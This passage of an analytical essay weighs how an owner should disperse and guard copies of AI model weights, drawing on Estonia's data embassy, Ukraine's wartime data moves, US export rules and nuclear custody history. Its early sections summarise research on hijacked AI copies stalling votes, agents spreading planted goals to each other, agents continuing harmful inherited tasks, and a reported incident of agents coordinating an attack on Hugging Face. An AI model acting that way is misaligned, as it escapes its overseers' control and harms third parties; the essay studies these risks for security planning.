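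An owner could let different models vote, but the sites would no longer run interchangeable copies. If three sites run one model and four run another, the owner has two sets of weights to keep secret and fewer backups of each. Different models may also disagree more often for reasons unrelated to hijacking, which makes it harder to reach the required number of votes.

Even identical models can disagree, because AI models often choose their words partly at random, whereas majority voting relies on working machines giving the same output for the same input. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that this randomness makes the classical guarantees inapplicable to networks of AI agents, meaning models that use tools and take actions. That seems too strong when each copy must choose from a short list of permitted orders, since ordinary software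 can check whether two orders match without interpreting the text behind them. The objection applies much better to copies that negotiate freely.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer tested such negotiation in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026). Groups of four, eight or sixteen agents had to settle on a number between 0 and 50 that one of them had initially proposed. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number. Of 600 runs without traitors, only 41.6 per cent ended in valid agreement, and the rate fell from 46.6 per cent with four agents to 33.3 per cent with sixteen. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs and the smaller in 15.8 per cent. Merely telling the larger model's agents that there might be traitors lowered their success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

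The researchers then added between one and four traitors to eight honest agents. The traitors rarely led a group to a false agreement, but they often prevented it from agreeing at all. Against a retaliatory force, a hijacker may succeed just by stalling the decision. Both models were small and from the same family, so current leading models may do better.

### When copies influence one another

Byzantine fault tolerance also assumes a limit on the number of hijacked copies, but a hijacked copy might recruit others. The survey of agent security makes this objection too, and several experiments in 2026 measured how easily such recruitment can happen.

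In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues planted an idea in one of six agents working on a shared software project, along with instructions to spread it. Each agent ran for 30 turns. Harmless ideas spread in every model tested. An ideology of AI supremacy spread in three of six, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted it. The idea spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other agent.

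In a second experiment, agents met in pairs along chains of up to ten steps, and the researchers wiped their conversations between meetings. Messages designed to make agents perform an action and pass the message on had the following success rates.

| Where the spreading agent kept the message | Success rate per meeting |
|---|---|
| First agent, planted by the researchers | 61% |
| Identity file, which the software loads at every start | 55% |
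| Other files | 17% |

Resistance varied by model and did not depend simply on ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues also failed to make text-only messages spread through a simulated social network, and they describe the risk as real but currently limited.

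At these rates, infection could quickly defeat a vote. Suppose an adversary hijacks one of seven copies, which then contacts each of the other six once. The adversary needs two more copies to exceed the number the vote can tolerate. If each contact has a 17 per cent chance of converting a copy, the adversary succeeds 27 per cent of the time. At 55 per cent, it succeeds 93 per cent of the time. If the other six instead faced only the original, independent 2 per cent chance of hijacking, it would succeed 0.6 per cent of the time. This comparison is only illustrative, because the experimental agents weren't guarded copies with real authority. But identical copies do share the model's susceptibility, so either all of them are fairly resistant or none are.

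Agents may be more likely to continue harmful work than to begin it. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks using four model set-ups. The agents took harmful actions in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent when they inherited an unfinished task that another agent had apparently begun harmfully. The rates for inherited tasks were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harm directly. The researchers used a modified model to produce the harmful beginnings and tested only one handover at a time, so they did not show a chain reaction.

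Wu and colleagues did the work after an incident in July 2026, when agents run by OpenAI used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation they cite found that about 700 of the board's roughly 1,200 participants joined the attack. OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to one of its own research models, not to an outside hijacker. Still, an owner can't assume that copies with separate tasks will act independently. In a test of one common set-up, Wu and colleagues also passed information between two software containers that an operator might have thought were isolated. Disconnecting the receiving container from the network stopped the transfer.

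Restricting contact may only delay the spread if the copies still read one another's work. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports 12 runs, each with 30 agents that shared files and three that began with a planted goal. An agent's position in the network affected when it first encountered the goal, but once exposed, agents adopted it at similar rates wherever they were.

An owner can avoid much of this danger by allowing voting copies to exchange only signed choices from a fixed list, with no explanations or shared files. A hijacked copy could then cast a false vote but would have no text to hide an argument or instruction in. The copies couldn't discuss situations the list doesn't cover, so a person with authority would have to decide those cases, if the copies could still reach one.

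## Does a copy in another country gain protection or lose it?

Putting a copy in another country protects it from events that affect only the owner's country, such as an invasion, an earthquake or a court order against local data centres. But it also exposes the copy to a second government, which can enter the building, pressure the staff or change its mind about hosting it.

Suppose the owner has three copies at home. As in the earlier example of a shared event, each has a 30 per cent chance of destruction, and 10 of those percentage points come from a war that would destroy every site in the country. The chance of losing every copy is 11.0 per cent. A fourth copy at home would lower it only to 10.2 per cent, but a fourth copy abroad, with an independent 30 per cent chance of destruction, would lower it to 3.3 per cent.

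The foreign copy can be worth a greater risk of capture because it brings ten times the benefit. If C = D and each home site has an independent 2 per cent chance of capture, a fourth copy at home is worth adding only if its own chance of capture is below 0.8 per cent, compared with 8.2 per cent for a copy abroad. These figures are illustrative and assume that the foreign copy's fate doesn't depend on what happens at home.

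### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia arranged to keep copies of important state data in a data centre in Luxembourg so that the state could keep working after a huge cyberattack or an invasion. Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept* explains that Estonia can also run services from there if necessary. According to GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg*, the plan covered ten priority databases, including the treasury's information system and the registers of pensions, businesses and identity documents. Euronews (2019) reported that the hosting cost Estonia 200,000 to 300,000 euros a year.

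The two countries signed an agreement in June 2017. Its text is in *Projet de loi* No 7185 (2017), the bill that Luxembourg's government put before its parliament, the Chambre des Députés. The agreement gives Estonia several protections:

- Luxembourg's officials, including police and soldiers, may not enter the premises without Estonia's approval;
- the premises and the data are exempt from search and requisition, and the data count as Estonian state archives;
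- Estonia's equipment has immunity from every form of legal process;
- Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them;
- Luxembourg must protect the premises as well as it protects its own, which the bill's commentary takes to mean NATO standards of physical security.

Siim Sikkut, the Estonian government's chief information officer, told Euronews that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". According to the bill's explanatory notes, however, the data centre is not legally an embassy, and the Vienna Convention, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies, doesn't apply to it. Estonia therefore has a strong promise from Luxembourg, but the data centre isn't Estonian territory, and the agreement is subject to international and EU law, supplemented by Luxembourg's own.

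### What immunity cannot stop

The promise binds only Luxembourg. It has no effect on a third country's missiles or on a thief who breaks in through the network.

Luxembourg also keeps some influence over the site. Its officials can assume they have Estonia's approval to enter during a fire or other emergency that needs immediate action. The agreement gives people no immunity, so the police could question or arrest a technician even though they couldn't search the machines. If the technician knew a password or held a key, this could matter more than the ban on searching the machines.

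If Luxembourg broke the agreement, Estonia could negotiate and then take the dispute to a tribunal of three arbitrators. Each side has two months to appoint one. If the appointments are incomplete after three months, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make them. Arbitration could settle a disagreement about rent, but it couldn't reverse the theft of AI weights, which someone could copy in less than an hour.

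Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. That is plenty of time to move a file, but the owner of a running copy would also need to find another building and move the chips. When the agreement ends, Luxembourg may hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify that person, Luxembourg must protect the data and equipment like its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia claims them. After an invasion, a government in exile and a government installed by the occupier might both claim them, and Luxembourg would have to choose. The owner of a sealed copy can reduce this danger by giving the key in advance to people it trusts, since a rival claimant can't use the file without it.

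The agreement suits a stored copy better than a running one with military tasks. Estonia may use the premises only in ways compatible with international law and with the agreement's purpose, which is hosting data and information systems. A copy that helped pay pensions would probably be acceptable, but one that launched cyberattacks might not be. It could also make Luxembourg a target, much as hosting an ally's nuclear weapons can make a country a target.

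### Ukraine's move under attack

Estonia negotiated in peacetime, but Ukraine had to act within weeks. Its parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, passed a law on cloud services a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*. On 12 March, 16 days into the invasion, the government allowed state and local authorities to put their systems in clouds outside the country. The Verkhovna Rada's 18 March announcement, *Ukraine strengthens its cybersecurity under the martial law* (2022), reported that parliament had adopted another law letting state bodies use foreign cloud servers for their systems and public registers.

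According to Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*, Ukraine could keep backups of its public registers in foreign clouds or on separate physical media in its diplomatic missions during martial law and for six months afterwards. It could not keep them in occupied territory, in Russia, in countries under sanctions or in countries allied with those states through military or customs agreements, such as Belarus and Armenia. These rules excluded the hosts most likely to give Russia access to the data.

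Ukraine's deputy minister of digital transformation said that by June 2022 the country had moved about 150 registries or their backups abroad, or was discussing doing so (GigaLaw's *Ukrainian Government Officials Start Storing Data Outside Country*). Amazon said it had helped move more than 10 petabytes of data from 27 ministries and many universities, schools and companies (Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud*). That is more than 5,000 times the size of a two-terabyte model, so the size of the weights wouldn't prevent an AI owner from doing the same. These figures don't show whether anyone stole the data from its new hosts.

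A Ukrainian official told The Odessa Journal that systems could go to clouds in NATO countries but that the register of conscripts would stay in Ukraine. An AI owner could similarly send a general model abroad and keep at home a version trained on military secrets.

An embassy could keep an encrypted copy of an AI model on a disk in the ambassador's safe, whereas ten petabytes of data would need a room full of equipment. Unlike Estonia's data centre, an embassy has the full protection of the Vienna Convention, which also gives its diplomats immunity. The model couldn't run there, however, and because spies target embassies, the owner would have to keep the decryption key elsewhere. A company has no embassies, so it would need a government's help.

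Ukraine's six-month limit did not last either. Dev.ua reports that a later government resolution allows state registers to stay in foreign data centres after the war. A copy sent abroad for an emergency may stay there for years, and the risk of capture lasts as long as the copy remains there.

### The UAE relaxes a rule after the strikes

*Data-location rules* require organisations to keep certain data inside a country. They limit the number of places where data can leak and keep the data within the national regulator's reach, but they leave every copy exposed to the same war.

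The United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states usually have strict rules of this kind for customer data, as Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) explains. The law firm Hadef & Partners warns in *Crisis management understanding data localisation rules in the UAE* that automatically switching UAE-hosted data to overseas data centres during a crisis can lead to criminal liability.

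The March strikes disrupted several banks, including First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, according to EnterpriseAM. By 10 March, nine days after the first strikes, the central bank had reportedly temporarily allowed banks to move some data abroad. Abdul Aziz Al Ghurair, who chairs the UAE Banks Federation, confirmed in May that lenders could host data outside the country during the crisis (The National, *Tiny Iran war relief vs huge Covid aid reflects limited economic impact*, 2026).

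The central bank doesn't seem to have abandoned the rule. Bankers told Unlock Blockchain that the central bank was approving foreign recovery sites case by case and had made no permanent change. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect the country's planned sovereign financial cloud to leave less room for special arrangements.

The strikes increased the chance of losing everything at home, so the regulator accepted a risk it had not accepted before, even though foreign data centres were no more secure against theft. The permission was useful only because the damage came in stages, so an AI owner under similar rules should ask for permission in peacetime. The owner could offer to keep only a sealed copy abroad and hold the key at home until the regulator agrees to release it.

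### The American attempt to control exports of weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, tried to regulate where companies could keep the weights of advanced models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that sending advanced models to any foreign destination increases the risk of theft or diversion, even if the recipient is trustworthy and the country is an ally with strong export controls. It also accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

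The rule created a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, exporting such weights anywhere required a licence unless an exception applied. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 listed allies and partners and refuse those for other countries. Neither Estonia nor Luxembourg was on the list.

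The main exception let companies headquartered in the United States or a listed country store weights elsewhere, though not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An American company could therefore have kept a copy in Luxembourg or the UAE without an individual licence if the building met security conditions. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* summarises these as baseline protection for chips and data, cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and standards for vetting staff.

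The classification did not cover open-weight models or closed models weaker than the best open ones. BIS also placed no new restrictions on using a model through its public interface, so foreigners could still query a model whose weights they couldn't hold. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the controls did cover certain weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. A foreign owner could have needed American permission to move its own weights between two other countries.

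BIS's reasoning supports counting each foreign host as an added risk of theft, though the rule does not quantify that risk. BIS justified foreign storage by customers' needs rather than by the possibility of an attack at home. An owner worried about war also has to weigh the benefit of having a copy abroad that could survive such an attack.

### What governs weights hosted abroad now

The rule never took full effect. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The deadline for the storage conditions was January 2026. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in force a year after the announcement. In August 2026, the eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, part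 of the government's online code of regulations, still listed the conditions for storing weights abroad.

A new rule formally withdrew the old one on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule removed classification 4E091 and the exception that contained the storage conditions. Sanctions and other general export restrictions still apply to an American owner, but no classification now covers advanced weights specifically. An owner that wants security standards at a foreign site has to put them in its contract with the host. The withdrawn conditions and RAND's security levels would be reasonable starting points.

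The United States still controls the chips that a running copy needs. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. If a strike destroyed a cluster there, its owner might need American permission to replace it. A stored copy is much less affected because it needs no AI chips until someone runs it.

Even chips already in place can become subject to a new requirement. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs authorisation if it starts to provide computing power equivalent to more than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An AI owner with a reserve cluster should check who else uses it, because a host that rented the idle chips to a Chinese company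 without authorisation could put its supply of American hardware at risk.

WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations. The United States introduced one policy, stopped enforcing it and replaced it with another in less than two years. Building a data centre can take longer than that, so an owner should choose a site that would still be useful if the export rules changed again.

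### Compelled access

Governments other than the host country's may also be able to demand a copy. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud-storage providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, in response to a valid warrant or order. Congress passed it while Microsoft was contesting a warrant for emails on its servers in Ireland. Legislators were thinking of messages and customer records, but the act would probably also cover model weights that a customer stores with an American cloud company.

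A copy on an American company's servers in Frankfurt may therefore be within reach of both German and American authorities. If the owner keeps copies in five countries with that company, a single American order could reach them all, however far apart they are.

Officials need legal process to obtain data under the CLOUD Act, usually in a criminal investigation, and the act does not itself require a provider to decrypt data it has no key for. But an order that produces readable weights gives a government another copy. The owner should then include that government's servers in n, although it can't inspect or guard them.

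Estonia tried a commercial cloud with Microsoft in 2014 and found it didn't offer enough control. In Luxembourg, Estonia owns the equipment and Luxembourg's government provides the premises, so no cloud company has to hold the data. An AI owner can get some of the same benefit by renting space and running its own machines, but it must pay for the staff and security that a cloud company would otherwise provide.

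Other laws let authorities demand the key. Under Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, authorities that have lawfully obtained encrypted data can order anyone who holds the key to disclose it or decrypt the data. Refusing can lead to two years in prison, or five in a national security case. A sealed copy in Britain is therefore much safer from compelled access if everyone who holds its key is beyond the reach of British courts. In general, an owner should keep the key outside both the host country and the hosting company's home country.

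### A test for a prospective host country

An owner can adapt the test for the next copy by estimating three chances for each country it considers:

- q, the chance that the foreign copy is unusable if every home copy has been lost;
- h, the chance that the host government seizes the copy or compels access to it;
- r, the chance that the owner disables the copy before that government can run it or read its weights.

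If t is the chance that anyone else captures the foreign copy, the total chance of capture there is

c_f = 1 − (1 − t)·(1 − h·(1 − r))

The copy is worth adding if

D·L·(1 − q) > C·c_f·(1 − c)ⁿ

where L is the chance of losing all n home copies. The table uses the three home copies from the start of the section, with L = 11.0 per cent and c = 2 per cent, to give the highest chance of capture that the owner should accept abroad.

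| Chance that the foreign copy is unusable after the home copies are lost (q) | Limit on c_f if C = D | Limit if C = 5D | Limit if C = 20D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 2.1% | 0.53% |
| 30% | 8.2% | 1.6% | 0.41% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 0.93% | 0.23% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.23% | 0.06% |

q depends on the owner as well as the host. The UAE would be a poor reserve site for an owner in Bahrain, because Iranian drones struck both countries in the same campaign. For an owner in Canada, a war in the Gulf would be unlikely to coincide with the loss of every site at home. Politics matters as well as distance. A neutral host might have a 1 per cent chance of closing the site in an ordinary year but a 50 per cent chance after the owner has lost a war, when the victor can put pressure on the host. The second figure is the relevant one, because the owner would need the foreign copy after such a defeat.

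A treaty such as Estonia's should lower h, and so should a host with independent courts and a record of keeping similar promises. There are too few past cases to calculate h, but an owner can still compare countries by asking which officials could order a seizure, how quickly they could act and whether anyone would have to tell the owner.

Whether the copy passes the test can depend on whether its owner can disable it. Suppose t is 1 per cent and h is 5 per cent. If the owner can't disable the copy, its total chance of capture is 6.0 per cent. If the owner would succeed nine times in ten, the chance falls to 1.5 per cent. With q at 30 per cent and C = 5D, the copy fails the test in the first case and narrowly passes in the second. But a disabled copy can't help the AI survive, so every likely reason for disabling it also raises q.

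A sealed copy is the easiest to disable, because the owner only has to withhold the key. A running copy is much harder to disable, because its weights are already readable and the host can cut the network before a shutdown order arrives. The owner could make the copy stop unless it receives a new authorisation every week, which would limit how long a government that seized it could give it orders. But the copy would also stop a week after an attack destroyed the owner's command centre, perhaps just when the owner's allies needed it. Weekly authorisation therefore suits a foreign copy that serves customers, while a sealed copy with no time limit is better if its only purpose is to survive.

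## What did nuclear forces learn about dispersal and custody?

A foreign copy that stops unless it is authorised every week is hard to misuse, but it may have stopped by the time its owner needs it. Nuclear-armed states have faced a similar choice since the 1950s and have a far longer record of near misses than AI owners do.

The American political scientist Peter Feaver describes the choice as a conflict between "always" and "never": a nuclear weapon must always fire when the proper authority orders it to and must never fire otherwise. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects studies of four countries whose control of nuclear weapons came under strain during political upheavals. In the introduction, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais explains why the two demands conflict. A state disperses its weapons, moves them around and gives commanders advance authority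 to decide when to use them so that the weapons survive and can fire. To prevent theft and misuse, it concentrates the weapons, leaves them in place and holds the codes centrally. Tertrais finds that procedures tend to favour "always". In the 1950s, for example, the American air defence command could fire nuclear weapons in combat without the president's specific approval.

This *always/never dilemma* closely resembles the AI owner's problem, because dispersal helps with "always" and makes "never" harder to meet. But an enemy can also defeat "always" without attacking the weapons, by killing the only people who can order their use.

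### American weapons on allied bases

The earliest American bombs were fairly safe in storage because they were incomplete. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005), an MIT paper, explains that crews carried the fissile material in a separate capsule and inserted it on the way to the target. Crews couldn't do this once aircraft began carrying bombs under their wings, and after 1957 the United States built its weapons sealed and complete. The sealed weapons were quicker to use, but a thief no longer had to find two parts.

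By the early 1960s, the United States had dispersed about 7,000 nuclear weapons to NATO commands. In 1960, a team from the congressional committee on atomic energy visited some of the European bases. *Beyond Crises*, Bunn's chapter in the same volume, describes one base where aircraft with foreign pilots and fully operational American weapons stood ready to take off. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, quotes an account of such scenes in Germany and Turkey. When the sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot a pilot who took off without permission, Harold Agnew, an American weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

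Keeping armed aircraft on the runway helped ensure that the weapons could "always" be used when ordered, because the planes could leave before a Soviet strike destroyed the base. But ensuring that they were "never" used without authorization then depended on how well a teenage guard could shoot.

The visit led the United States to develop *permissive action links*, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. In 1962, President Kennedy's National Security Action Memorandum 160 ordered technical controls on the weapons dispersed to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. Elliott says that the locks were originally meant to stop an ally from using the weapons. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the government gave Congress that reason, but Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, worried more about an American officer acting on his own.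 An AI owner likewise worries about both the host of a distant site and its own staff there.

Wiesner also reported that hundreds of weapons were in countries such as Greece and Turkey, which were not particularly stable and sometimes fought each other. The small American guard forces could not have prevented a seizure in a crisis. In 1974, Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup backed by Greece's military government, and the two allies came close to open war. A coded lock could have delayed either government's use of a seized weapon but could not have prevented the seizure.

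Security at the bases improved slowly. Sokolski and Tertrais report that in the mid-1970s a small group of terrorists could easily have stolen tactical weapons in Germany. Senator Sam Nunn visited a NATO nuclear base in those years and found demoralised guards who described regular drinking and drug use. In the early 1980s, about half the American weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks. Elliott says early locks allowed unlimited attempts. A thief who needed ten seconds per attempt could try all 10,000 codes on a four-digit lock of that kind in about 28 hours.

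Dispersal also gave adversaries more people to target. In 1981, the Red Brigades, an Italian terrorist group, kidnapped the American general James Dozier, a senior NATO officer. They held him for 42 days and questioned him about where NATO kept its nuclear weapons and how it guarded them. An AI owner that opens a reserve site should assume that everyone who knows the site's address and security arrangements could face similar pressure.

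### How a coded lock changes the choice

With a coded lock, someone who holds a weapon cannot fire it without the code, so the state has to protect the codes as well as the weapons. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, maintenance was the main engineering problem. A technician who exposed the lock to replace its power supply might learn the code, so the weapons could not all share one code. Engineers considered giving each small batch of weapons its own code, with a universal unlocking message that only the president or a lawful successor could send.

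This required a way to derive each batch's code from the universal one without letting anyone work out the universal code from a batch's code. Otherwise, a technician who unlocked one bomb to change its battery could have learned how to unlock the entire arsenal. American systems now use public-key cryptography for this. The AI equivalent would be a separate key for each stored copy, so that an engineer who tests one copy doesn't learn how to open the rest.

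Elliott describes the remaining difficulty of deciding where to hold the codes. If one headquarters holds them all, an enemy can disable the entire force by destroying that headquarters or cutting its communications. But the further down the chain of command the codes go, the more likely someone is to steal or misuse them.

The table applies the earlier illustrative chances, 30 per cent for destruction and 2 per cent for capture, to each of four weapon sites and each centre that holds the codes. It assumes that the outcome at each site or centre is independent of the others, that any surviving centre can unlock any surviving weapon, and that nobody can defeat the lock without a code.

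| Where the codes are | Chance that the owner can't fire any weapon | Chance that an adversary can fire a captured weapon |
|---|---|---|
| No locks | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| One centre | 30.6% | 0.16% |
| Two centres | 9.7% | 0.31% |
| Four centres | 1.6% | 0.60% |

When four centres hold the codes, locks reduce the risk of misuse by more than 90%. They also double the risk that the force can't respond, though that risk starts low. When only one centre holds the codes, dispersing the weapons achieves very little, because a single strike on that centre can disable them all.

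These benefits disappear if commanders keep each code beside the weapon, since whoever captures one also gets the other. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the Minuteman missiles, reportedly made its locks just as useless. Elliott writes that it set every code to eight zeros so the locks could not delay a launch, and that the locks stayed inactive until 1977. The command's officers had to make sure the missiles would fire, and they treated the locks as an obstacle. An AI owner could meet the same resistance from staff whose job is to restore service quickly.

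In the late 1970s, American planners began to worry that a Soviet strike on the country's leaders would leave its arsenal intact but unusable. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a backup system for this problem, activated in times of tension, that lets certain combinations of officials or commanders arm a weapon jointly. Britain gave even more priority to ensuring that its submarine missiles could be used. Each submarine carries, in safes its officers control, the material needed to arm its missiles and a letter from the prime minister about when to use them. This makes sense for a submarine because it is hard to find and harder to board, advantages that an AI copy in a rented room in a foreign data centre lacks.

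A lock also has to hold until the owner finds the stolen weapon. In another chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais, political scientists Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan point out that even the best locks only delay someone who wants to use the weapon or the material inside it.

### When custodians had to choose sides

Pauly and Sagan suggest asking of any close call whether good design or luck prevented a disaster. In Algeria in 1961, it was mostly luck. Four French generals seized Algiers in April to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up the territory, while a nuclear device was awaiting a test at Reggan in the Sahara. One of them, Maurice Challe, telephoned Jean Thiry, the general running the test, and asked him to keep the "little bomb" for the rebels. The government in Paris ordered Thiry to detonate it as soon as possible. He seems to have hesitated, but he detonated the device on 25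 April. The rebels had given up a few hours earlier, but the staff at the base did not know that.

Tertrais, writing in Sokolski and Tertrais, rejects the traditional story that de Gaulle brought the test forward to keep the device from the rebels. He concludes that de Gaulle mainly wanted to show that he was still in charge, although people at the site did fear a seizure. He also disagrees with the terrorism expert Brian Jenkins, who dismissed the whole story as a myth. The hurried test produced only about 5 per cent of the planned energy, according to the engineer Pierre Billaud. Before the test, staff drove the device's core to the test tower in a small Citroën while the guarded convoy travelled empty.

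The rebels could not easily have used the device even if they had captured it. The mechanism that assembled it was in the tower, about 50 kilometres from the stores, and the device was not built to be carried away and fired. Someone who steals AI weights faces a much smaller obstacle, because chips that can run them are available elsewhere.

The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons in most of its republics when it began to break up. Nikolai Sokov, in Sokolski and Tertrais, describes how a crowd near Baku, Azerbaijan, blocked a runway in January 1990 to stop bombers from taking nuclear weapons to Russia. One crew fired its cannon into the concrete to drive people back. The details come from one unnamed participant, though a second source confirmed the outline. Moscow then withdrew tactical weapons from almost all the republics outside Russia, apparently leaving them only in Belarus, Kazakhstan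 and Ukraine by the spring of 1991. It moved them so quickly that record-keeping suffered, and some stores received more warheads than the rules allowed. The storage problems lasted about 15 years. An owner that recalls AI copies in an emergency could likewise lose track of where they all are, and so no longer know n.

In August 1991, the leaders of an attempted coup cut President Mikhail Gorbachev's communications and took away his nuclear launch console. He regained control of it after about 73 hours. According to Sokov, the seizure required only three officials to cooperate: the head of the KGB, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Dispersing the weapons could not have prevented it, because the plotters took over the command system.

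When the Soviet Union dissolved that December, guards at the nuclear sites had to decide which government to obey. In May 1992, two military units that stored nuclear weapons at air bases in Ukraine swore allegiance to the new state. This gave Ukraine physical control of some weapons but not the codes to arm them. Russian missile experts estimated that Ukraine could gain operational control of the nuclear weapons on its territory within nine months. American pressure and the cost of maintaining an arsenal helped persuade Ukraine to give them up, and by 1996 Russia had them all. Despite many rumours, Sokov found no evidence that any weapon had gone missing.

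The locks on nuclear weapons gave diplomats time to negotiate. If an AI owner's state split in two, a host with a running copy could start using it the same day, without breaking into the site or opening a lock. The owner should therefore ask whom the local staff would obey if two governments each claimed to be lawful.

### Moving weapons to hide them

Pakistan has moved nuclear weapons or their parts to protect them from attack, but accounts of how safely it does so conflict. Feroz Hassan Khan served in the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the arsenal. In his chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais, he writes that the division dispersed nuclear assets into silos during a standoff with India in 2001 and 2002 and made them "impenetrable". He also says that Pakistan has never been in danger of losing control of its arsenal. Interior minister Rehman Malik went further in 2011,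 calling the weapons "200 percent safe". The following year, Samar Mubarakmand, whom Pauly and Sagan identify as chairman of the national engineering and scientific commission, said that he could leave a weapon on a road for ten months and nobody could detonate it.

The journalists Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder, relying on unnamed sources, reported in 2011 that Pakistan moved nuclear materials in unmarked civilian vans with very little security, to hide them from the United States. Pauly and Sagan treat this report and the officials' assurances as opposite extremes. Feaver cites the report as a reason to doubt that outsiders know enough to judge Pakistan's system. The officials had an obvious motive to reassure people, and readers can't check what the journalists' sources told them. The two sides may also have been talking about different risks, since Mubarakmand's claim was about detonating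 a weapon and the report about the vans bears on whether someone could steal one.

A nuclear weapon in an unmarked van is harder for satellites to spot than one in an armed convoy, but easier to steal. Pauly and Sagan describe how a militant attack on India could cause a crisis in which Pakistan moved its weapons out of guarded bases to protect them from an Indian strike, making them easier for militants to steal. An AI owner that opens reserve sites when war seems likely has a similar weakness, because an adversary could create a false alarm to bring the copies out of storage.

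Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, argued in a 2004 newspaper article republished by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation that the threat from thousands of American warheads forced Russia to scatter its own across the country and keep them ready to fire. Russian bombs became unreliable after only eight to 12 years, compared with more than 30 for American ones, so they had to travel regularly to and from a factory in the Urals. By his estimate, nearly 1,000 were in transit or temporary storage at any time. A small arsenal kept at a few sites near the factory would have been much harder for thieves to reach, but easier for an American strike to destroy.

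Blair was arguing that both countries should take their missiles off alert, and his figures are more than 20 years old. Still, there is some evidence that terrorists had noticed the opportunity. Bunn reports that in 2001 terrorist teams scouted Russian weapon storage sites and apparently the trains that carried the weapons.

The number of journeys depends on maintenance as well as dispersal. A force of 5,000 bombs has to send about 500 to the factory each year if they last ten years, or about 170 if they last 30. Model weights don't decay, but an owner that updates ten sites every month makes 120 deliveries a year. These deliveries can be much safer than moving bombs if the owner sends encrypted copies and delivers the keys separately.

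China chose to concentrate its warheads, which Mark Stokes's chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais attributes partly to the Cultural Revolution, when rival factions fought over nuclear facilities. As of 2013, China stored warheads at a central underground complex and lent small numbers to missile regiments, which kept them apart from the missiles. Gregory Giles notes in a later chapter that this makes China more vulnerable to a disarming strike, and that China compensates by keeping the details secret. An AI owner could follow this example with one or two hidden stores of copies, but it would rely heavily on secrecy and would have to assume that a spy could reveal every location at once.

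### What thieves have actually taken

Bunn warns that these crises are only a small part of the history of nuclear security. The known thefts involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium rather than weapons, and in his view they did not happen amid political turmoil. The International Atomic Energy Agency recorded 18 confirmed cases of theft or loss between 1993 and 2007. Three were accidental losses, and five of the other 15 involved less than a gram. Bunn counted about 20 well-documented thefts, including cases that governments had not confirmed to the agency.

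His point about turmoil depends on what counts as turmoil. Ten of the 18 cases date from 1993 to 1995, when Russia was in severe economic difficulty. In two of the three largest, Russian authorities arrested people who had stolen uranium from a nuclear facility. Sokov argues that poverty and new opportunities to spend money greatly increased the risk from insiders in those years. The collapse of the Soviet state probably made the thefts more likely, even though they did not happen during a coup.

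Bunn considers complacency a more important cause of poor security than political crises. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US government set no security rules for private companies that held weapons-usable material. It assumed the companies would protect the material because it was so valuable, although the theft of enough material for a bomb could have harmed society far more than the company. The theft of AI weights could likewise harm society far more than the company that held them.

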